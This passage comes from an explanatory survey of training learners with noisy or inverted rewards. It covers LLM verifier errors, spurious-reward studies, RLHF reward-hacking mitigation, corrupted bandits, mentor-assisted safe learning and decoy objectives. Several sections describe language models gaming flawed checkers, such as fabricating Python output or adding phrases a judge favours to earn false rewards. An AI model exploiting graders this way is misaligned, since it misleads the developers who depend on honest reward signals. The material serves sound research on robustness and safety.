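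Rad and colleagues summarise their result as "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. They estimate that halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed. The delay can be much longer near the end, though. With an accurate verifier, cutting an already small p to a tenth takes about three times as many steps in total. If the verifier sometimes rejects right answers, it takes about ten times as many. These rejections keep the standard deviation from shrinking as the model improves, so the advantages don't grow to compensate as wrong answers become rarer.

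A KL penalty changes the conclusion more seriously, because it pulls p back towards its starting value and training settles where the penalty balances the reward. Suppose a model gets a question wrong half the time, and the penalty is set so that training with an accurate verifier lowers this to 18%. If a quarter of the verifier's marks are flipped, the error rate settles at about 30%, and more training doesn't help. A fully inverted verifier would raise the error rate to 82%, rather than the 100% it would reach without the penalty. As in OpenAI's accident, the penalty limits how far the model moves but doesn't correct the direction.

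When J is positive, the right approach that was most likely at the start gradually displaces the other right approaches, so the model loses variety even as it improves. When J is negative, the equations predict a similar displacement among wrong approaches.

### Code generation with a noisy verifier

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used about 10,000 problems, eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They ran each program against its tests, then flipped some of the results at random. The model initially solved 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs, the results were:

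| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. Rad and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't show whether the runs with positive J would eventually have reached the same accuracy.

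The last row fits the formula less well. At a J of −0.1, the model should initially get worse about a third as fast as it improved when 70% of wrong programs were accepted. Instead it lost nearly all its ability, whereas the gain at 70% was 1.8 points. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model writes longer answers, which exceed the length limit and score zero even when they were on the right track. These extra rejections would push J further below zero.

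Accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting right ones at the same J of 0.3. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) had found the same asymmetry in agents that received rewards from vision-language models. Rad and colleagues connect this asymmetry to how fast p falls late in training, but that reasoning would make false positives less harmful, because p falls faster when the verifier never rejects a right answer.

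The standard deviation s in their own formula explains this better. When the model solves 12.8% of problems and the verifier makes only false rejections, the verifier accepts about 4% of programs and s is 0.19. When it makes only false acceptances, it accepts about 74% and s is 0.44. Dividing by a smaller s gives larger advantages, so learning should start about 2.3 times as fast with false rejections. This assumes very large groups. With eight answers per group, most groups in the false-rejection case contain no accepted program, and the predicted ratio falls to about 1.25. That is still in the right direction, but smaller than the ratio between the gains of 3.2 and 1.8 points.

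### How much random error other models tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found much greater tolerance of false rewards in maths. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems and flipped the rewards for a random share of them, so that every right answer to those problems earned 0 and every wrong one earned 1. With 40% of problems flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

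The failure at 50% fits the theory, but the result at 40% looks almost too good. J is 0.2 there, so learning should be around five times slower, yet the model had levelled off within 150 steps. (Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average, so the formula may not carry over exactly.)

A second experiment suggests why. Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "first, I need to", at 0.025 per phrase. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning and ran out of space before answering. They conclude that training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. If so, almost any reward that favoured step-by-step working would have raised the score, and the 72% is weak evidence that the model learned something new from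 false rewards.

Gupta and Joshi report that a weaker model in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions, although J was 0.4. Lv and colleagues note that the model had gained little even from accurate rewards.

When 30% of questions are flipped, J averages 0.4, but this average may hide part of the problem because J is 1 on 70% of the questions and −1 on the rest. Training improves the model overall only if what it learns on the unflipped questions carries over to the flipped ones. A model that already knows how to solve the problems can pick up a general habit of working carefully, while one that doesn't may just learn wrong answers to particular questions.

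Researchers disagree about whether flipping answers individually does less harm. Lv and colleagues argue that it only slows learning. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of code generation in which flipping 10% of individual marks lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping whole groups up to 15% of the time left the best score within 2 points of a run without flips. In another study they cover, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, either of which can turn a delay into a lasting loss. It also left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of updates, and adding it back recovered about 6 points.

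Reversing the reward has a clearer effect. Some developers score open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. According to Gupta and Joshi, negating the rubric lowered a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving out some of the criteria lowered it gradually. They interpret negation as a negative J and omission as a smaller positive J.

### Errors the model can trigger

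In all these experiments with random flips, the model can't do anything to make a false mark more likely, but many real verifiers make mistakes that depend on what the answer looks like. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such mistakes into an otherwise accurate checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which both started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when the marks were accurate.

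In one version, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for accurate marks. The models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, since they had no way to run it, rather than simply adding the word to their usual working. For the sum above, one model wrote suitable code but reported a result of −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637.

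When the trigger was "Certainly" instead, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The models opened with "Certainly!" and then mostly worked through the sum as before. Once every answer contained the word, every answer got the same reward, so the models had nothing more to learn from.

The J rule can't predict the collapse. If a verifier only makes false acceptances, q1 is 1 and J can never be negative. Suppose 98% of a model's answers use ordinary working and are right 20% of the time, while 2% use made-up Python output and are right 1% of the time. The checker accepts all the Python answers and otherwise makes no mistakes:

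| Approach | Share of answers at the start | Truly right | Marked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary working | 98% | 20% | 20% |
| Made-up Python output | 2% | 1% | 100% |

The checker accepts only about 2.5% of wrong answers at first, so J is about 0.975. But the Python approach earns five times as much reward, and as the model moves towards it, the rate of false acceptances rises to nearly 100% and J falls to nearly zero. A bandit learner makes the same mistake when reported rewards are inflated more for one arm than another. The average error rate at the start is a poor guide to later error rates, because training changes which answers the checker receives.

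Egashira and colleagues measure how dangerous a trigger is by its conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have if the marks were accurate. For the Python approach in the example, it is about −0.47. They repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases as triggers and found that the outcome depended on this number and on how common the phrase was at the start:

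| Trigger at the start | Its answers are better than average | Its answers are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy plateaus | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | The trigger spreads and accuracy plateaus | The trigger mostly dies out |

A checker with a lower error rate can even produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues first used a checker that accepted any answer within a set distance of the correct one. Within about 50 training steps, nearly every answer was close enough to pass, so accuracy plateaued. They then halved the range by accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but both models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo3, likely because it taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

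False rejections were far less harmful, even when they were almost universal. When a checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. A model can avoid false rejections by changing how it writes, and the reward then still favours right answers. False acceptances are rewarded, so training doesn't push the model away from them. But if a checker rejects every answer in a subject, the model can't avoid the rejections and gets no information about that subject.

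These were simple sums with errors that the researchers had planted. Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures in verifiers that nobody had deliberately corrupted. A model trained against one language-model judge produced "Thought Process:" as 94% of its outputs, because the judge tended to approve openings that looked like reasoning. Against another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But some false acceptances were hard to exploit. With programming tests that missed some errors, the training reward rose by 8.4 points more than it should have, while accuracy on separate problems barely changed.

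Egashira and colleagues found that when they used an accurate checker in every tenth step, models that would otherwise have plateaued mostly just took longer to improve. Preventing the "python" collapse required an accurate checker in every second step. Even then, the models generally kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The flawed checker then accepted every answer, so all the learning came from the accurate steps.

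### Can random rewards make a model better?

If a verifier scores answers at random, J is zero and the model shouldn't improve. But in 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that the gains mostly disappeared on problems from AIME 2025, a more recent American maths competition, and that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

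Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping. GRPO compares a token's new probability with its old one (a token is a word or part of a word) and stops rewarding further change in the favoured direction once the ratio passes a limit. If the limit is a 20% change, a token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 before clipping stopped an increase, which is impossible, but clipping stops a decrease at 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the limits are 0.012 and 0.008, and the token can reach both. Random rewards push each token up and down equally often, but clipping removes some of the downward pushes on likely tokens and none of the upward ones, so those tokens become even more likely.

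On this account, the model already tended to reason in a style resembling computer code, and the random rewards strengthened that habit, which happened to help with maths. Comparison with the "python" experiment suggests that writing code without running it improved one model's answers and ruined another's, so a reward that merely strengthens existing habits can help or harm.

Clipping is consistent with the bandit theory. Rad and colleagues show that its effect is of order η², which is negligible next to the main effect when the learning rate η is small. At J = 0, however, the main effect vanishes and only small effects like this one remain. It is unclear whether they are large enough to explain 21 points.

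A different explanation is that the test problems were already in the model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to complete it. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%. Wu and colleagues also trained with random rewards, fully inverted rewards and rewards for matching a common wrong answer. On a new benchmark that couldn't have been in the model's training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. These results are strong evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The explanation also fits the lack of gains on AIME 2025.

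*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside Qwen models and identifies layers that appear to switch them from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Real improvement would produce the same pattern, so this criterion assumes part of what the study sets out to show.

Memorisation alone doesn't explain why random rewards would lead a model to produce answers it has memorised. The push towards those answers could come from clipping.

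Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), dispute both accounts. They argue that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and that clipping mainly makes the model's choices less varied. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and they took their training problems from datasets that aren't among the published sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses the objection that the model had already seen the training problems, but not Wu and colleagues' objection that it may have memorised the test.

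Their alternative explanation is that the effect of random rewards depends on how strong the model is. Making a model's answers less varied helps if its most common answer is usually right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives various wrong answers otherwise. If training makes it settle on its most common answer, its accuracy on that question rises to 100%. On a question where its most common answer is wrong, accuracy falls to zero. A strong model's most common answer is right on more questions, so it gains overall, while a weak model loses. This would explain why some models improve and others deteriorate under the same random rewards.

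These explanations can all be partly true, and the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Random rewards also fail to help in some Qwen experiments. At J = 0, Rad and colleagues' model gained only 0.6 points on programming problems. Lv and colleagues' training failed on MATH-500 itself, though they used a different Qwen model and applied flips to whole questions.

Results for incorrect labels can also be unreliable because some of the labels may be correct. Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm, describes work by Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang on an earlier claim that training with "100% incorrect" answers reduced performance by only 5%. Many of those answers turned out to be right. With more carefully selected wrong answers, performance fell by over 9%.

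Even that is surprisingly small. If the answer key is always wrong, a right answer never earns a reward and a wrong one sometimes does, so J is slightly negative and the theory predicts collapse. The model must have gained something else from training, perhaps better formatting or more careful working, that outweighed the push towards particular wrong answers. However, it did lose some of its range. Gupta and Joshi report that when the model could make several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

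### Protecting the sign of a learned reward

Tasks such as writing summaries have no answer key, so developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model's errors can give an answer's advantage the wrong sign, and training then makes a poor answer more likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, April 2026) proposed a way to reduce the influence of answers whose advantage sign is in doubt.

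A reward model typically turns each answer into a list of numbers h and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them, with weights w. An answer's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average, so it equals w times the difference between h and the group's average list. The smallest change in w that can bring this to zero has length

Δ = |A| / (distance between h and the group average).

A small Δ means that a slightly different reward model would have scored the answer on the other side of the average. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two answers both lie at a distance of 2 from the group average and have advantages of 0.5 and 0.1, which gives Δ values of 0.25 and 0.05. At ε = 0.1, the first keeps 60% of its advantage. The second has its advantage multiplied by −1, so training makes that answer less likely instead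 of more likely. In practice, the algorithm sets ε so that the advantages of a chosen share of answers in each batch change sign.

Ono and colleagues trained models against a small reward model and used a larger one as a stand-in for the true reward. The table shows how often the larger one scored the trained model's answer higher than one written by a person. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, BSPO changes how the reward model is trained, and AdvPO uses pessimistic estimates of the reward.

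| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six combinations of model and task tested. In the sixth, summarization with Qwen2.5 1.5B, it did no better than Dr. GRPO. It helped most when the reward model had little training data, and it added almost no computing time. Under SignCert-PO, the reward model's accuracy on new answers stayed around 60% during training, while under Dr. GRPO it fell towards 50%, which is chance level.

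Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings using the larger reward model, which a developer without access to the true rewards couldn't do. The method still needs a KL penalty, and with a very small one it collapsed as Dr. GRPO did.

Δ measures how easily an advantage's sign could change, not whether the sign is correct. Flipping the sign of every weight in w flips the sign of every advantage but leaves each Δ unchanged. SignCert-PO would therefore rely on a fully inverted reward model exactly as much as on an accurate one, and it wouldn't have caught the bug in OpenAI's code.

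## How can a learner avoid bad outcomes when its feedback may be false?

A learner recovers more easily from falsely high rewards than from falsely low ones, because it plays an arm it overrates more often and soon collects evidence that the arm isn't so good. It stops playing an arm it underrates, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

A greedy learner always plays the arm with the highest average reward so far. Suppose it has played each arm ten times, with seven successes for A and four for B. If four of B's failures had been reported as successes, B's average would be 0.8 and the learner would switch to B. Accurate reports would then pull that average below A's 0.7 after about five plays, and the learner would lose about 1.5 in reward. If four of A's successes had instead been reported as failures, A's average would be 0.3 and the learner would also switch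 to B. It would return to A only if B's average fell below 0.3. In about two games out of three that never happens, and the learner loses 0.3 a round for the rest of the game.

### The hot stove effect

A greedy learner can abandon a good arm even when every report is accurate. If it tries A and B once each, there is a 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 chance that A fails and B succeeds. A's average is then 0, and B's stays above 0 because it includes a success, so the learner never plays A again. An attacker who always reports A's first play as a failure raises this probability to 0.40, the chance that B succeeds.

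Jerker Denrell and James March described this pattern in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't do so again, but won't sit on a cold one either. They argued that learning by repeating what has worked creates a bias against risky and unfamiliar options.

The bias can be strong. Suppose a safe arm always pays 0.5 and a risky arm pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, so both average 0.5. A greedy learner that starts with the risky arm and leaves it once its observed average drops below 0.5 is certain to leave it eventually, because in a long enough series of fair coin tosses, tails will at some point be ahead. Even if the risky arm pays 1 with probability 0.6, the learner still abandons it with probability 2/3.

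Exploration lets a learner recover from false feedback. An epsilon-greedy learner that explores in 10% of rounds plays a neglected arm about once in 20 rounds, so it would recover from a single false failure of A within a few dozen rounds. Learners that tolerate corruption keep returning to an arm even after many bad reports. But returning to an arm that may be harmful is only sensible if another bad outcome would do no lasting harm.

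### Mistakes that can't be undone

Regret bounds limit a learner's total loss, on the assumption that it can learn from small losses and keep playing. The UCB bound of 187 over 10,000 rounds allows about 620 plays of B. If each play of B had a 1% chance of ending the game, a learner that made all 620 would have about a 0.2% chance of surviving. Even a learner that matched the Lai–Robbins lower bound would play B about 49 times and have a 39% chance of ending the game.

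*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) traces the problem to assumptions in most theory. Standard online learning assumes that the learner's actions have no permanent effect on its environment. Reinforcement learning allows permanent effects, but its guarantees usually assume that the agent can recover from any action or that someone resets it after each episode.

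Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem in a follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. As in the earlier game where the first choice fixed every later reward, ordinary regret does not capture the loss, and no learner can guarantee low policy regret.

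The agent therefore needs something besides trial and error, such as knowing a safe way to behave from the start or having someone to ask.

### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell give the learner a mentor. In each round the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole game. The learner never sees these payoffs, because in real life one can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

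Regret here is the mentor's probability of survival minus the learner's. The learner's total extra risk has to shrink as the game gets longer, and it should also ask the mentor less and less often. Driving the average risk per round towards zero isn't enough, because even a 0.1% risk in each of 10,000 rounds leaves about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving them all.

The main assumption, local generalisation, is that if the mentor takes action a in situation x′, then taking a in a similar situation x is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in x. Formally, the payoffs of these two actions in x differ by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

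Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption isn't enough by itself. Without further restrictions, a learner that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations, represented by numbers from 0 to 1, into many small sections. Each section has its own safe action, and the learner can't infer it from answers about other sections. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the learner has to guess in at least 90% of the sections and gets about half of those wrong. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so about 450,000 of them leave around a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

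So the mentor's policy must also come from a family simple enough to learn, and the learner must know the family. One version of the result allows an adversary to choose every situation. Another allows a broader range of families but requires the situations to be somewhat random. Under either set of conditions, the following method works:

1. Keep a weight for each policy in the family, and lower it when the policy disagrees with one of the mentor's answers. Use the weights to draw a policy for this round.
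2. Among past situations where the mentor chose the action that this policy now recommends, find the one most similar to the current situation.
3. If even that one is too different, ask the mentor and do what they would do. Otherwise, take the recommended action.
4. Also ask in a small random share of rounds to keep the weights up to date.

The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the similarity test limits how dangerous each one can be.

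The number of questions depends heavily on n, the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. Over T rounds, the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 paper and as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the 2025 paper. The table applies these rates and the matching rates for regret to a million rounds. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so its figures show only how the methods scale.

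| n | Questions, 2024 | Questions, 2025 | Regret factor, 2024 | Regret factor, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The newer method asks fewer questions but has a slightly weaker safety guarantee. With ten measurements, both would still ask in more than half of the million rounds. Plaut and colleagues also extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. In environments with irreversible actions, their learner's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking falls to zero.

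### A helper who lies

These guarantees compare the learner with the mentor, so they still hold if the mentor lies, but they are no longer useful. Suppose the mentor always names the more dangerous of two actions. The local generalisation assumption depends only on the size of the difference between two payoffs, so it still holds when the actions are swapped. If the learner's family of policies includes this inverted policy, the learner will come to copy it and be about as unsafe as if it always followed the mentor's advice. It can't detect the problem because it never observes a payoff. If the family excludes the inverted policy, the mentor's answers will eventually contradict every policy the learner considers possible, so the learner can at least tell that something is wrong.

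Occasional lies are also dangerous, because the learner obeys every answer it receives and one lie in the wrong situation can cause the catastrophe. Asking three independent mentors and following the majority would help. If each is wrong 1% of the time and there are only two actions, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Over 100,000 questions, that means about 30 wrong answers instead of about 1,000, which could still be too many if any one of them might be fatal.

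*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the learner abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. As in the version with a mentor, the regret bound is useful mainly when a few measurements can describe each situation. The learner can abstain without feedback, but it still needs feedback to find out where it can safely act, and positive feedback that is false could lead it to act where it shouldn't.

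### Staying close to a known safe arm

In 2016, Yifan Wu and colleagues introduced conservative bandits, which use an existing safe arm instead of a mentor. They had in mind a company that wants to test new strategies without letting revenue fall much below its current level. After every round, the learner's total reward so far must be at least 1 − α times what the safe arm would have earned.

If B is the safe arm, with a known mean of 0.4, and α is 0.1, the learner's average reward must never fall below 0.36 a round. Each play of B adds 0.04 to its safety margin. An untested arm might yield no reward, so trying it could use up 0.36 of that margin. The learner therefore plays B nine times before it can try A in round 10, and at first it can play A only about once every ten rounds. After about 38 plays of A, a cautious estimate of A's mean rises above zero, and each further trial uses less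 of the margin. After about 160, the estimate exceeds 0.36 and the learner can play A freely. Wu and colleagues showed that this caution adds a term proportional to ln T/α to the regret, so halving α doubles that term.

The learner calculates its safety margin from observed rewards, so the margin can become meaningless when failures are reported as successes. Suppose a third arm always fails, but every failure is reported as a success. Once the learner has tried this arm enough times to trust it, the learner's records show a comfortable surplus while its true average reward falls towards 0. Successes reported as failures do much less harm here, because the learner just stays with B and earns 0.4 a round. Overrated arms are therefore the greater danger for a learner that aims to stay above a minimum, whereas for the greedy learner it was underrated ones.

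A learner that knows the corruption budget C can subtract it from its observed total before checking the margin. With C = 50, it would have to play B for another 1,250 rounds before trying any other arm. If there is no limit on the false reports, it can count every play of an arm other than B as earning zero, whatever the report. It would then use other arms in at most one round out of ten, so its true average could never fall below 0.36, provided that B's mean is 0.4. But even if it always chose A in those rounds, it would earn only 0.43 a round, compared with 0.7 for always playing A.

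### Learning from old data with the wrong rewards

In offline learning, the learner can't explore because it has only a record of past choices and outcomes. A common approach is to be pessimistic, which in a bandit means subtracting the UCB bonus from each arm's average instead of adding it.

For example, a doctor's records might contain 1,000 uses of treatment A and ten of treatment B, with every outcome reversed. A's observed average is 0.3 and B's is 0.6. With the bonus formula used earlier and T = 10,000, their pessimistic scores are about 0.16 and −0.76, so the learner correctly chooses A. It would also choose A if the records were accurate, because the doctor already preferred A and ten cases of B are too few for the learner to depart from that preference. With 1,000 records of each treatment, it would choose B.

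In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in simulated robots. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms. Some agents received the true rewards, and others received zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. Many of the agents with wrong rewards moved well and avoided falling. They sometimes did better than agents trained on the true rewards, and they often outperformed both the robots in the data and agents trained only to imitate those robots.

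The explanation combines pessimism with the way people usually collect data. When a one-legged hopping robot falls, the recording stops, so a fall leads to a future that the data doesn't cover. A pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst about that future. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts each later step by 1%, so that a constant reward is worth 100 times as much in total. With the signs reversed, the possible behaviours compare as follows:

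| Behaviour | True reward per step | Value with reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Moving fast | 0.8 | −80 |
| Falling almost at once | Unknown after the fall | About −100 |
| Standing still safely | 0.1 | −10 |

If the data contains only fast movement and falls, the agent learns to move fast. But if it also contains robots standing still, the agent learns to stand still, because that keeps it within the data and scores better than moving fast under the reversed reward. Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will learn good behaviour from a wrong reward if every behaviour that stays within the data and that the reward might favour is good.

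Their results on three kinds of simulated robot fit this account. With wrong rewards, the two algorithms with proven pessimism, ATAC and PSPI, generally did well on datasets where longer recordings came from better runs, and worse on datasets that mixed many styles of movement. Recordings of the third robot, the half-cheetah, all lasted 1,000 steps, so length did not indicate quality. Agents trained on its data with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation, which was enough for expert-level performance when the data came from experts. The choice of algorithm also mattered. CQL, which is popular with practitioners, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the two-legged walking robot.

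When using wrong rewards, the team removed the final step of each fall from the hopping and walking robots' data. This probably matters a great deal for reversed rewards. If the data had marked a fall as the end of the run, with no further rewards or penalties, falling at once would have been worth about 0 in the table, better than moving fast or standing still.

The recordings from 15 robot-arm tasks, such as pushing an object to a target, favoured success in a different way. A successful run counted as staying at the goal forever, while unsuccessful runs stopped after 500 steps. With wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI usually matched or beat imitation. The main exceptions were tasks where they did worse than imitation even with the true reward.

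Li and colleagues suggest measuring how much a dataset helps by training agents on each of the three kinds of wrong reward and taking the worst score. The measure is the best achievable score divided by the gap between it and that worst score. If the best achievable score is 100 and the worst score is 80, the measure is 100/20 = 5. It was infinite for the expert recordings of the hopping and walking robots, because even the worst agent did as well as the estimated best. This test would show a developer whether a good score depended on the rewards at all.

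In a safety benchmark, Li and colleagues deleted every recorded step that had a safety cost, then trained ATAC and PSPI as usual. The results were comparable with those of the best specialised algorithm for each task, although agents still incurred high costs in tasks that involved moving in circles. They describe these results as preliminary. The method relies on accurate safety labels instead of accurate rewards, so if the labels were inverted, it would delete the safe steps and keep the dangerous ones.

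Pessimism therefore protects a learner from false rewards to the extent that whoever collected the data chose good actions. If they usually chose bad ones, even accurate rewards wouldn't help much, because the learner would be too cautious to try anything else. More varied data gives the learner more actions to consider, which helps if the rewards are accurate but increases the risk of bad choices if they are inverted.

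### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation can reduce the damage when only a few rewards are false. A learner that picks the option with the highest observed reward will pick the one with the most inflated reward, if any are inflated. A quantilising learner picks at random from all the options that look good enough, so it is unlikely to pick one with a false reward if most of their rewards are genuine.

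In the simplest version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, makes a list of those with an observed reward of at least δ, chooses one at random and stays there. They assume that good states are common, so that for any δ at most a share δ of the states have a reward below it. With N states, the list then has at least (1 − δ)N entries. If at most q states are corrupt, the chance of picking one is at most q/((1 − δ)N). Otherwise the agent earns at least δ a round, so its average reward is at least

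δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)N)).

Raising the threshold δ leaves better states on the list but shortens it, so corrupt states can make up a larger share. If q of the N states are corrupt, the best choice is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which guarantees an average reward of (1 − √(q/N))². With 10,000 states and 100 corrupt ones, the threshold is 0.9. At least 1,000 states qualify, at most 100 of them are corrupt, and the agent averages at least 0.81 a round. The guarantee is about 0.94 with ten corrupt states and 0.25 with 2,500.

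An agent that maximises observed reward could earn almost no true reward in all three cases. Randomising the choice helps most when the false rewards lie exactly in the states this agent would choose, as they do when a bug produces the maximum reading. It would bring no benefit if corrupt states were scattered at random.

Ordinary exploration doesn't protect a learner as quantilising does. In one example, an honest state gives a reward slightly below 1, while a corrupt state appears to give 1 but has a true reward of 0. Most actions lead to the corrupt state. An epsilon-greedy agent prefers that state and usually reaches it even when acting at random, so it gets almost no true reward. A quantilising agent chooses between the two states rather than between actions, and has an even chance of going to the honest one.

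In many environments, an agent can't earn reward by staying in one place, and choosing at random among high-scoring policies doesn't reliably protect it from false reward, because those policies may all collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that chooses among policies with different sources of reward, but it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

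Quantilisation doesn't help much when every reward is inverted, because an observed reward of at least 0.9 then means a true reward of at most 0.1. If the rewards are evenly spread, an agent that chooses randomly among states with observed rewards of at least 0.9 earns about 0.05 a round, compared with 0 for one that always chooses the highest observed reward. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that random choice works only if the number of corrupt states is limited.

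### Objectives that are less harmful when inverted

A designer who can't rule out a flipped sign may be able to limit the harm it does. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this for very powerful AI systems in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page last updated in 2017. He worries that if a system had a complete description of what people value, a single flipped sign would make it seek whatever that description ranks lowest. The result could be worse than human extinction, and he calls such outcomes "hyperexistential".

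One possible fix is to add a decoy to the objective: a harmless event ranked below every other outcome. The table shows how this would work for a much simpler machine. The last row gives the outcome a learner would seek if its objective were inverted.

| Outcome | Detailed scores | One score for all harm | Detailed scores with a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
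| Machine breaks | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| Someone is hurt | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Machine prints a certain word | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| **Sought if inverted** | Someone is hurt | Either kind of harm | The word |

In Yudkowsky's version, the decoy is a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. An inverted system would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which would still be a catastrophe but not one of the worst kind. The decoy would also give anyone trying to blackmail the system something harmless to threaten it with.

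But he doesn't think this would work. A system able to redesign itself could realise that the paper would probably never exist if the system's objective didn't mention it. The surest way to prevent the event would then be to remove the decoy from its successor's objective. The designer could instead choose a decoy event that would occasionally happen anyway, but would then have to set its weight carefully so that preventing it didn't take over the system's work.

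Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out of an early system's objective. The system would carry out limited tasks, avoid side effects that its operators hadn't approved, and give death and anything worse the same label. Inverting the objective would then not single out the worst outcomes, because the objective doesn't distinguish them from death. By this reasoning, early systems shouldn't try to learn everything people value, since a full account of what people want also identifies what they most want to avoid.

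The middle column of the table shows a drawback of using one label. When nothing is inverted, the learner treats a broken machine and an injured person as equally bad. Yudkowsky's proposal merges only the most extreme outcomes, so the lost detail would rarely affect ordinary decisions.

OpenAI's accident with GPT-2 in 2019 made sign errors seem less hypothetical. In a later online discussion of these ideas, one participant noted that a decoy works only if the error inverts the entire objective. If the error inverts just the part that describes human values, the system still avoids the decoy and seeks the worst outcome. Such partial errors are plausible because a reward and a penalty can have separate signs in the code, as they did in OpenAI's.

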